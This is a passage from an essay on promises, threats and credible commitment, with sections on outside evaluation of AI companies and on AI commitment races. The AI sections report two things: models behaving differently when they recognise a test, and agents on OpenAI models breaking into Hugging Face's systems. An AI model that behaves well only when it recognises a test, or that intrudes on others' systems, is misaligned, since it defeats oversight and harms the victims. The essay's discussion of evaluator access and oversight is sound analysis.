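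A variant called PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot but exploits programs that cooperate unconditionally, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. Readable code determines which dispositions can succeed, but not which one is best.

*Game Theory with Translucent Players*, by Halpern and Pass, shows how partial readability can have a similar effect. Standard game theory assumes that when a player considers changing her plan, the other's plan stays the same. Halpern and Pass allow her to think that the other may notice the change and respond. Suppose Ann and Ben will choose at dawn, and Ann is sure that Ben intends to help. She gets 3 if they both help. If she switches to staying home, she gets 5 if he does not notice and 1 if he does, so she should help if she thinks he is at least 50 percent likely to notice. If she is only 80 percent sure that he intends to help, he has to be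 at least about 56 percent likely to notice.

This reasoning is less controversial than Gauthier's because Ann can accept it and still be a straightforward maximizer. It works only while Ben can still respond, so it gives her no reason to help him once he has finished working in her field.

Language models can already play games of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs that competed with other programs whose code they could read. Some of the programs were cooperative, some sought only the highest payoff, and some were deceptive. An agent benefits from reading another's code only if it can understand it.

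The model that writes the program is much harder to read than the program. Anyone with a copy can run the model and observe its behavior, but it may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organization that looks for deception in AI models, mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behavior. An untrustworthy model could therefore behave well on a test that it recognizes.

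### How a company becomes readable

A company has no facial expressions to help others judge whether it will keep its word, and a developer of advanced AI keeps much of the evidence about its conduct secret. It can make itself easier to judge by giving outsiders access. How much they learn and can tell others depends on the terms of that access.

Early arrangements for outside checks on AI companies were narrow. In August 2025 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. That autumn METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with access to some internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety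 institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry 2026).

OpenAI tried a closer arrangement from July 21 to August 11, 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site by OpenAI staff and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

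The last condition makes a favorable summary much less informative. Suppose a company with sound safeguards gets a favorable report 90 percent of the time and a negligent one gets one 30 percent of the time. A favorable report then triples the odds that the company is sound. If the negligent company can quietly remove damaging evidence, and so gets a favorable report 60 percent of the time, the report multiplies those odds by only 1.5. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in later evaluations.

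### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks who were quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

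The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone placed at one developer from working at another at the same time. By October 8 Anthropic's position had reportedly softened. Anthropic said that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

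The companies' concern about secrecy was reasonable, since a leak could harm them even if the evaluator was honest. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

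A company can use a reasonable concern as a pretext, and information that reveals a trade secret may also be the best evidence of a risk. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. On October 14 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, with any redactions and limits on access openly disclosed.

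### METR at Anthropic

The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had equipment, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did this because it wants public accountability but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, some of which could help malicious actors or competitors. It also linked the arrangement to the White House accord that it and five other companies had signed in September.

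The terms, as CNA reported them, were these:

- METR's staff may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of models, meaning the design of the models themselves.
- Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices.
- Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories.
- METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic withheld.

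Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic plans three tiers, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but may also publish without approval, while those in the lowest investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier with a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it might expand SecureBio's rights afterward, so evaluators also have to earn trust through their record.

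An assessment METR published on November 5 shows how much outsiders can learn from access to a company's staff and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic since August 12, conducting about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

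METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. It had the right to redact any non-public information in the post, which went beyond the narrow categories it announced in October, two months after the work began. METR could say that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

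Readers therefore know where the gaps are, which they would not have known under the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot. They still have to trust METR about what the gaps contain, but that is better than trusting Anthropic, because METR loses nothing directly if the news is bad for Anthropic. METR also has its own funding, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

### OpenAI's second arrangement, and what access leaves unread

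On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to have six people at OpenAI for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

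Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics thought these terms fell well short. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that assessors could talk freely only to pre-approved employees and could not read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the program did not meet Altman's commitment.

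The objection about messages and informal conversations matters because they could show an outsider how a company behaves when a safety rule gets in its way. Tests of a model show whether its safeguards work today, but they reveal much less about whether the company would keep them if a rival were about to overtake it, which is what someone relying on a pledge most wants to know. Records of past disputes and who won them probably come closest to making a company's disposition visible.

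An evaluator who may not see how a model is built would also find it hard to confirm that a developer was keeping an agreement not to build models whose written reasoning humans cannot follow. In 2026, some OpenAI employees proposed that developers make such an agreement, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The article also reports that OpenAI later dismissed three researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information.

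Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. METR and Redwood, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks, but banks do not choose their examiners.

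## Deciding whether this case may be an exception

Suppose Ben has judged Ann's character as well as he can and has decided to trust her. Each autumn he leaves his seed corn in her dry barn, and she promises to return it at sowing time. This spring a poor family has lost its seed to mice. Ann has nothing to gain, but after weighing everyone's interests fairly, she thinks the corn would do more good in the family's field than in Ben's.

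Suppose Ben is 1 point better off if Ann stores and returns the corn than if he stores it himself, and 20 points worse off if she doesn't return it. If he thinks she will return it with probability *p*, his expected gain from relying on her is *p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 20/21, or about 95 percent. The family would gain 22 points from the corn, so giving it to them does 2 points of good this year (22 less Ben's loss of 20), while returning it does 1.

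Suppose a case like this comes up one year in ten, and Ann considers giving the corn away each time without ever telling Ben that she might.

| Ann's policy | Total good over ten years |
|---|---|
| She always returns the corn | 10 |
| She gives it away one year in ten, and Ben does not know | 11 |
| She gives it away one year in ten, and Ben knows | 0 |

The last row is 0 because Ben would lose an average of 1.1 points a year by relying on a promise that Ann keeps 90 percent of the time. He therefore stores his corn at home every year, so the nine ordinary years bring no benefit and the family gets nothing. If the chance that Ben learns of the policy at the start is greater than one in eleven, Ann does better to return the corn every time.

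### Rules of a practice and moves within it

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, argued that someone in Ann's position should not weigh the results. He distinguished justifying a practice, an activity defined by rules, from justifying an act within it. A legislator asks whether a law against theft benefits society, while a judge asks only whether this man stole. Likewise, people have good utilitarian reasons to maintain the practice of promising, which lets them plan together because each person who promises gives up the right to decide later by results. Ann may still ask whether a recognized excuse applies to her, but "it was best on the whole" is not one. Rawls thought that an adult who offered it had not understood what promising is.

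This was a reply to Ross, who assumed in his example of 1,000 units of good against 1,001 that a utilitarian must judge every promise on its merits. Rawls thought a utilitarian could judge the practice instead, and he used punishment to show why the practice should leave officials or promisors little discretion. He imagined "telishment", an institution in which officials may secretly frame an innocent man whenever they think this would benefit society. People could not tell whether a convict was guilty or whether officials might frame them next, and Rawls doubted that such an institution would do any good. Ann's secret exceptions have a similar effect on a small scale, since Ben could never know whether this was the year she would give his corn away.

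Rawls explains well why people should not want promising to include a general exception for better results, but it is less clear that he gives Ann a reason to follow the rules this spring. He compared promising to chess, in which a player cannot justify a move by arguing that the game would be better with different rules. But a chess player who breaks the rules has merely stopped playing, whereas Ann would be feeding a family, and she may know that she is breaking the rules of promising. As Liberman notes, Rawls later argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that someone who benefits from a just practice and then breaks its rules takes unfair advantage of those who keep them. This gives Ann a reason, but it rests on fairness, and a person who cares only about results may not accept it.

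### The charge of rule worship

A year after Rawls's article, Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, argued against the idea that a utilitarian should follow a good rule when breaking it would do more good. A rule that gives the best result in 99 percent of cases is an excellent guide for anyone who is in a hurry or cannot judge impartially. But if someone has worked out the results, trusts the calculation and knows that this case belongs to the other 1 percent, Smart thought it "superstitious rule-worship" to obey. He compared a person who obeys anyway to a sailor who calculates his true position but still steers by an almanac that is right 99 percent of the time.

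Smart applied this to a secret deathbed promise like the one Ross described. In his example, he has promised a friend dying on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, but a hospital could do more good with it. Smart thought he ought to give the money to the hospital. He added that in practice he would probably keep the promise, and that other people would be right to condemn him if they found out he had broken it.

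Smart's argument depends on the agent knowing that the case is an exception, and he admitted that people calculate in their own favor. An unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce, for example, will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children. Even a modest error rate matters when real exceptions are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 promises are real exceptions, a person who recognizes 90 percent of them and mistakes 5 percent of ordinary cases for exceptions will identify 9 correctly and about 50 wrongly. When he concludes that he has found an exception, he will be right only about 15 percent of the time. To be right more often than not, he would have to misjudge fewer than about 0.9 percent of ordinary cases. Smart could accept all this as a reason to distrust one's calculations. It doesn't affect his point about a perfect calculator, but no one who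 makes a promise calculates perfectly.

Brad Hooker built a theory partly on people's tendency to see their own case as an exception. It holds that an act is wrong if the best code of rules would forbid it, and that the best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people internalized it. Hooker thought this code would require people to keep promises even when doing so brings no benefit, because promises are often burdensome and people allowed to break useless ones would persuade themselves that theirs were useless. Smart had objected that a rule-based theory gives the same verdicts as ordinary act utilitarianism once it includes the rule "do what has the best results". Hooker replied that complicated rules are harder to teach and absorb, and that beyond some point another exception is not worth the added difficulty.

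Liberman objects that this reasoning rules out too much. People who want to escape a promise will be just as quick to decide that it conflicts with a more important duty or rested on false information, yet those are sometimes good excuses. She suggests on Hooker's behalf that outsiders might judge such excuses better than the promisor can, so a code could allow the excuses and have others blame anyone who misuses them.

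Liberman's survey also covers theories that change what counts as a good result. Philip Pettit has suggested that keeping a promise could be good in itself. Peter Railton replied that this abandons the consequentialist project of explaining moral goodness in terms of nonmoral goods such as pleasure. Michael Smith proposed that each person should aim to meet the expectations she has raised. This gives people a special concern for their own promises but gives up the impartiality that many consequentialists value. Liberman doubts that any traditional consequentialist theory can match all our ordinary judgments about promises, but she does not think this alone refutes consequentialism.

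### Whether known utilitarians could rely on each other

Smart wanted utilitarians of his kind to spread their view as widely as possible. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson asked what would happen if they succeeded. Suppose Ann and Ben are perfect act utilitarians and each knows that the other is. Ann has promised to meet Ben at the mill. Going there does good only if he will be there, and he will go only if he expects her. But he has no reason to expect her unless he thinks she has a reason to go, and her only reason is that he will be there. So the promise doesn't create the expectation that would make it useful. Hodgson concluded that people who always applied the utilitarian principle correctly would lose the benefits of promising and truthful speech, and so do worse by their own standard than people who followed ordinary moral rules.

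Peter Singer replied that a promise can work as a truthful report of a strong intention, and that utilitarians could see the value of a practice of promising and act to support it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15 Singer, “Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?”* (2009) finds both replies weak. If Ann's promise means only that she expects to help unless something better comes up, it is closer to a forecast she may revise. And one breach harms the practice so little that almost any benefit would outweigh the damage. Hodgson had anticipated the appeal to the practice. He thought that utilitarians who trained themselves to keep promises even when breaking them would do more good would have partly given up applying their principle.

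The philosopher David Lewis gave a shorter answer in 1972. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he objected that Hodgson tacitly allowed his utilitarians to know only what he had stipulated in the example. Real people know much more. If Ben knows that people who say "the mill" have always gone to the mill, he has reason to expect Ann there, so she does the most good by going. Ann and Ben can use this record even if it comes from people who did not judge each promise by its results.

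Lewis's reply works for the meeting, where both people want the same thing once they expect it. It helps less with the seed corn, because Ann may think it best to give the corn away even though Ben fully expects it back. Ben can rely on her only as far as he can predict her judgment, which in the example is 90 percent of the time, and he needs 95 percent. So Hodgson seems to have been wrong that people known to be act utilitarians could give each other no assurance, but they could give too little when the person relying on them has much to lose.

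### Promises without a practice

T. M. Scanlon thought that breaking a promise wrongs the promisee whether or not a practice of promising exists. Liberman (2020) describes an example in which two strangers from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river, and each one's hunting weapon has landed on the other's side. They manage to promise to return the weapons despite sharing no convention of promising. According to Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), which discusses this spear and boomerang example, Scanlon concluded that breaking a promise is wrong for reasons connected to the reasons against misleading people in general.

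*A plethora of promises — or none at all* (Cholbi, 2013) quotes Scanlon's Principle of Fidelity in full. The principle applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect something, knows that the other wants to be assured of it, and aims to provide that assurance, and both of them know all of this. The first person must then do what she led the other to expect, unless the other releases her or there is some special justification. Ann's case clearly meets these conditions. On this account, she cannot excuse herself by saying that one broken promise won't weaken the practice, because her duty is to Ben.

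Critics have asked where the expectation comes from. If the stranger across the river expects his spear back only because he thinks a promise binds, then the promise must bind before the expectation exists. Niko Kolodny and Jay Wallace raised this difficulty and proposed a hybrid view in which a social practice helps create the expectation and a principle like Scanlon's explains why disappointing it is wrong. Cholbi points out that utilitarians could also adopt such a principle, since assurance makes people better off, but they would then often have a duty to make promises as well as keep them. Two people who would be happier married might be obliged to marry, though most people consider marriage optional.

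### Pricing an act as if everyone knew

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that a person can use without settling these disputes. Christiano (2013) set out an earlier version in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*. In the later version, quoted in Hoffman's *Taking integrity literally*, he compares the results of his options as any consequentialist would, but pretends that choosing an option makes everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it. The procedure has three steps.

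1. List the options and estimate the results of each in the ordinary way.
2. For each option, imagine that the people concerned had known all along that you would choose it in these circumstances, and work out what they would have done.
3. Choose the option with the best results on that supposition.

In the seed corn case, returning the corn scores 1 at the first step and giving it away scores 2. But if Ben had known that Ann would give his corn away in a year like this one, he would never have left it with her. Giving it away therefore scores 0 at the second step, so she should return it.

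Secrets work similarly. Suppose Ben tells Ann about his debts because he wants advice, which is worth 10 points to him. Ann could warn a neighbor who is about to lend Ben money, which would add 3 points of good after subtracting Ben's embarrassment. But if Ben had known she would pass it on, he would have told her nothing, and she could have given neither the advice nor the warning. So a policy of keeping the secret is worth 10 points, compared with 0 for a policy of sharing it. Ann can still urge Ben to tell the neighbor himself.

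Some breaches pass the test. For example, Ben would still have left the corn with Ann if he had known that she would bring it a day late because she had to take an injured child to a doctor.

Ann has to count a loss that she knows did not happen, since Ben did trust her. This is odd, but someone who accepts functional decision theory will find it natural. Christiano also defended it as a good approximation for people who don't, because others base their expectations of a person on reputation, past dealings, what similar people do and their reading of the person's character. The person's decision affects or reflects each of these. He added that secrecy helps less than it seems to, because people treat a breach that was unlikely to be discovered as stronger evidence of bad character.

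Hoffman thinks the test fails when the people watching are hostile. A householder deciding whether to hide Anne Frank's family should not give moral weight to how disappointed his Nazi neighbors would be to learn that he is the sort of person who would. Christiano replied that the householder need only imagine them knowing that he would act subversively *if* he disagreed with them so deeply. Hoffman answered that the Nazis would punish that too, and that a sufficiently violent gang could use the test to make people surrender their principles. He thinks the solution somehow involves the distinction between relationships where one is trying to reveal information and those where one is trying to conceal it. For promises, it may be enough to count only the people whose trust one has invited. That would include Ben, whose trust Ann invited, but not the neighbors, since the householder never offered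 to help them find the family.

### Whether a calculating promise-keeper can be trusted

Ben might still prefer to leave his corn with someone who doesn't calculate whether to return it. Suppose another neighbor, Carl, regards giving away another man's corn as theft and never considers it, while Ann applies Christiano's test every spring. Both have always returned what people left with them. Carl would break his word only if he gave up his conviction, but Ann could break hers after a single mistake in her reasoning, or after correctly finding a case in which breaking it passes the test. Leaving his corn with her is worthwhile for Ben only if that happens in no more than one year in 21.

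Some consequentialists conclude that people like Ann should adopt real side constraints, meaning limits on their conduct that they respect without weighing the results each time. Because other people can partly see her motives, Ann would do more good overall if she came to find breaking her word abhorrent. She would acquire this aversion because of its good results, but once she had it, it would not depend on them. Like the mechanisms that MacIntosh discussed, it would have to be hard to undo, or Ben would again be unable to rely on her promise. She would sometimes keep a promise when breaking it would have been better, so it makes sense to adopt such a constraint only where trust is valuable and good exceptions are rare.

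The MIT handout makes a similar point about parents. A utilitarian should want people to love their children, even though loving parents will sometimes give their own child a small benefit when they could have given a stranger a much larger one. Vanberg's experiment suggests that many people already dislike breaking their word, even to strangers, so Ann probably has some of this aversion already and may mainly need to avoid arguing herself out of it.

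### Exceptions that leave trust intact

Even someone with a firm constraint has to know what it covers. Ben loses nothing by relying on a person who makes only exceptions Ben would have accepted in advance, and some kinds of exception clearly meet that standard.

The simplest is *release*. If Ann thinks the family needs the corn more, she can ask Ben. He may agree, or he may explain why losing it would hurt him more than she supposed, which she should know before she relies on her figure of 20. Smart's island case is hard largely because the promiser can no longer ask his friend, who presumably knew the money could go to a hospital when he chose the jockey club.

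*Conditions disclosed at the start* also preserve trust. Ann could promise to return the corn unless a family in the village has none to sow. If Ben can see a bad year coming, he will store his own corn that year and rely on her in the others. If he can't, he will accept her promise only if such years come less often than once in 21 years. Either way, she has not misled him. Ben must be able to check the condition. If Ann promised to return the corn "unless I think it better not to", he could only guess what she would think.

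A *trivial promise* can give way to a modest reason. If Ben would gain 1 point from Ann's visit and lose 1 by waiting for her when she doesn't come, he needs only a 50 percent chance that she will come to break even. Some philosophers in Liberman's survey tie the strength of a promise to the harm a breach would do, and others to how much the promisee cares about it. On either view, a promise isn't trivial just because it seems so to the person who made it. If Ann isn't coming, she should let Ben know if she can.

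Finally, a *grave emergency* may justify breaking a promise. Rawls allowed the defense that keeping a promise would have had extremely severe consequences, but denied that this permits weighing the consequences in every case. Lewis defended utilitarians against Hodgson but was not a consequentialist himself. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes his view that consequentialism is "all wrong as everyday ethics" but right as a limiting case, which Nolan takes to mean that duty and honor matter less than thousands or millions of innocent lives. A smaller disaster can be enough when the promise is small. If the seed corn were the only food left in a starving village, Ben could hardly complain that Ann had handed it out.

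The standard is what any reasonable promisee would accept, and Ann is poorly placed to judge that alone because she wants to help the family. But if the emergency is real, she should be willing to tell Ben about it immediately. If her plan depends on his never finding out, she probably already knows he would not accept it. Whether new facts have released her from the promise, and what she would owe Ben in compensation, are separate questions.

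## Commitments better not made: threats, brinkmanship and premature pledges

If Ann benefits from being someone who keeps her promises, she may benefit in the same way from being someone who carries out her threats. Gauthier illustrated this with the repair of a lane. Suppose the lane from Ben's farm to the public road runs past Ann's gate, and they have always repaired the shared stretch together. Ben realizes that Ann needs it badly enough to repair it alone, and he thinks of stopping. Ann would like to tell him that if he stops, she will too.

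Suppose Ann and Ben each get 3 when they share the work on the lane. If Ann works alone, she gets 2 and Ben gets 4, and if the lane falls into ruin, they both get 0. Ben would keep working if he believed Ann's threat to let the lane go to ruin if he stopped. But once he has stopped, she would lose 2 points and gain nothing by carrying it out, so he has no reason to believe her unless she is the kind of person who carries out such threats. Her promise to help with the harvest had the same weakness. Anyone who thinks she should keep that promise because being a person who would keep it got her harvest in needs to say whether she should also carry out the threat.

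### When a sincere threat is worth its risk

Suppose a country faces a 20 percent chance of an attack that would do it 100 units of harm. If it threatens to retaliate and means it, the chance falls to 2 percent. Its expected loss is 20 without the threat. With the threat, its expected loss depends on how much further harm retaliating would do to the country itself.

| Further cost of retaliating | Loss if the attack comes anyway | Expected loss with the threat |
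|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | 12 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 22 |

If retaliating brings a loss of 1,000, the threat is not worth making, even though it prevents nine attacks out of ten. At 500 it looks worthwhile, but the table assumes that the country never retaliates by mistake. A 2 percent chance that a false alarm sets off the retaliation would add 10 to the expected loss, raising it from 12 to 22. Any false alarm rate above 1.6 percent makes the threat worse than no threat. The table also leaves out the people whom the retaliation would harm.

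A bluffing country loses only 100 if the attack comes, so any bluff that brings the chance of attack below 12 percent is better than the sincere threat with a loss of 500. A country therefore has a reason to mean its threat only if its enemy is likely to see through a bluff.

### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) studied how people can make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt them too. One method is to give up the power to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) credits Schelling with discovering that someone trying to deter others may do better by being irrational, having fewer options or knowing less. A country can also hand the decision to people who are known to want revenge, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Removing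 the chance to reconsider makes the threat believable, but it also removes the chance to notice a false alarm.

Schelling's other method was to threaten a risk. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his picture of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse who disagree about what to do next. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. She only has to convince the other that she will put up with more danger than he will.

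A country that would lose 1,000 by retaliating can do something similar. Suppose it shows its enemy that an attack would carry a one in ten chance of escalating out of control, and this cuts the chance of attack to 5 percent. If the attack comes, the country loses 100, plus another 100 on average from the one in ten chance of losing 1,000, so its expected loss is 10. That is half what it would lose without any threat, whereas threatening certain retaliation at the same cost made it worse off than making no threat.

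Brinkmanship is dangerous because both sides can use it. If each escalation carries a 5 percent chance of disaster, six of them carry a combined chance of about 26 percent, though neither side ever chose a risk that large. It favors the side that tolerates more danger, and each may continue because it believes the other is about to give in.

### Kavka's paradoxes of deterrence

Kavka asked whether it could be right to make such threats. He described a defender who probably can't prevent a terrible and unjust attack without really intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack or less. But if the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka expected few real cases to fit, because bluffing usually has a fair chance of working, but he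 thought the nuclear standoff between the superpowers might be one.

He drew three conclusions, each of which contradicts a principle that most people accept. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A rational and good person cannot form this intention, since she sees conclusive reasons against the act, although a vengeful person can. It may therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself, for example by entering a program of reeducation that will make her want revenge. (His toxin puzzle, published five years later, raises the second difficulty without the morality.)

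Philosophers disagreed about the first conclusion. Dworkin (1985) reports in *Nuclear Intentions* that Kavka and David Lewis treated whether to make a threat and whether to carry it out as separate questions, while he and Gauthier held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no second justification. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) discusses a further criticism, that people who are ready to retaliate in this way must fail to see how irrational it would be.

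In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) saw no inconsistency in approving of the intention to retaliate while condemning retaliation itself, because forming an intention and acting on it are different things. But he denied that American nuclear deterrence was a case where the intention was right and the act wrong. After an attack, a commander could not know that a counterattack would achieve nothing but vengeance, because he would not know how much of the country survived, or whether a counterattack might disarm the enemy or stop the war. Lewis thought that an intention to counterattack only if it seemed right at the time was frightening enough to deter, because even a restrained nuclear strike would be dreadful and the enemy could never be sure of restraint.

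If Lewis is right, a country with a large arsenal can deter others without binding itself to do anything senseless. But his argument depends on the size of the arsenal. Ann has nothing comparable, so to frighten Ben she has to convince him that she would do something plainly against her interest.

### Why Gauthier changed his mind

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier defended the view that Dworkin shared. He argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, one cannot consistently reject the acts the policy requires. This applied the fourth step of his argument about promises to threats. Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation sensible only if the country had precommitted itself so that retaliation was certain.

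The same reasoning covers people who resist threats. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One has become a person who always carries out her threats, in order to enslave the other. His only defense is to become a person who always ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless she gets a coconut. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore her, although both would die.

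By 1994 Gauthier had changed his view. He now held that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had made no commitment. By this test it is rational for Ann to help with the harvest but not to ruin the lane, which would leave her with 0 instead of the 2 she would have had without the threat. She can see this in advance, so she cannot sincerely make the threat.

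Gauthier also distinguished the two cases by what she learns from the outcome. If Ben helps her because of her promise, the plan has worked, and she has learned nothing that counts against finishing it. If Ben stops repairing the lane despite her threat, she has learned that threatening him was a mistake, however sensible it looked at the time. He admitted that this argument undercut his earlier defense of deterrence, but said he was not altogether unhappy about it.

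Gauthier did not rule out every threat, because a person may have a policy of making them. Suppose that Ann makes ten similar threats to her neighbors over the years. Nine succeed, gaining her a point each, and the tenth fails. Carrying it out costs her 2 points, but the policy still leaves her 7 points ahead, so Gauthier would let her carry it out. If carrying it out would cost her 12 points instead, she would end up worse off than if she had never threatened anyone, so she could not sincerely adopt a policy that included it. Gauthier called a threat that would bring utter disaster on the threatener "apocalyptic" and held that a rational agent cannot sincerely make one.

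This limit is sensible, but it doesn't explain every difference between promises and threats. Ann owes it to Ben to keep a promise she made him, but she doesn't owe it to him to carry out a threat. People also seek out those who keep promises, but they have good reason to avoid those who carry out threats, or to become people who ignore threats. Gauthier suspected that threats might never be rational among fully rational people, which fits functional decision theory's advice to refuse blackmailers.

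*Credible commitments*, a set of lecture notes, recommends threats for deterring people and promises for getting them to act. A deterrent threat needs no deadline, so a country can leave a tripwire in place for decades. If it used a threat to make a rival dismantle a weapons program, it would have to set a deadline and check compliance, so it does better to offer aid or investment in exchange.

### Racing to commit first

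If each side would give way once the other had committed, both have a reason to commit quickly. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, generalized this by considering agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat, unless its reputation matters enough. So whichever agent commits first can largely control the other. An agent is second if it learns of or predicts the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time. Both agents would benefit if both thought longer before committing,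 but each loses by being the one who waits, so both commit early, when they know little.

In his example, two AI systems decide after a little thought to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have got. When they meet years later, they are committed to all-out war.

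The two standards can give different answers in ordinary cases. Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 points to divide, but Ben can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the points in the ratio 10 to 6, so Ann gets 6.25 and Ben 3.75. If each has sworn to accept no less than the share that one of these standards allots, Ann may hold out for 6.25 and Ben for 5. Each thinks the demand is fair, but together they are asking for 11.25 points.

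Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He replied that a program can bind itself just by altering its code, which makes devastating commitments easier and more credible, and that an AI able to threaten may be harder to retaliate against. To the objection that a capable system would see the trap, he replied that the pressure to commit comes before the system has finished thinking, when it may not yet be wise in the relevant ways. But he was not certain that the problem was big. He had once resolved always to follow the policy that would have looked best in advance, and was later glad that he could not really bind himself to it.

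The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* first argued that an agent could escape a commitment race by not modeling the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, narrower claim was that if the two sides' demands overlap only slightly, a well-designed commitment can keep the overlap from causing a disaster.

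Ann could refuse Ben just often enough to make his demand unprofitable. If she thinks 3.75 is a fair share for him and he insists on 5, she can accept 70 percent of the time and otherwise walk away. Ben then averages 3.5, so he gains nothing by insisting. They still usually reach a deal, which they never would if she always refused his demand.

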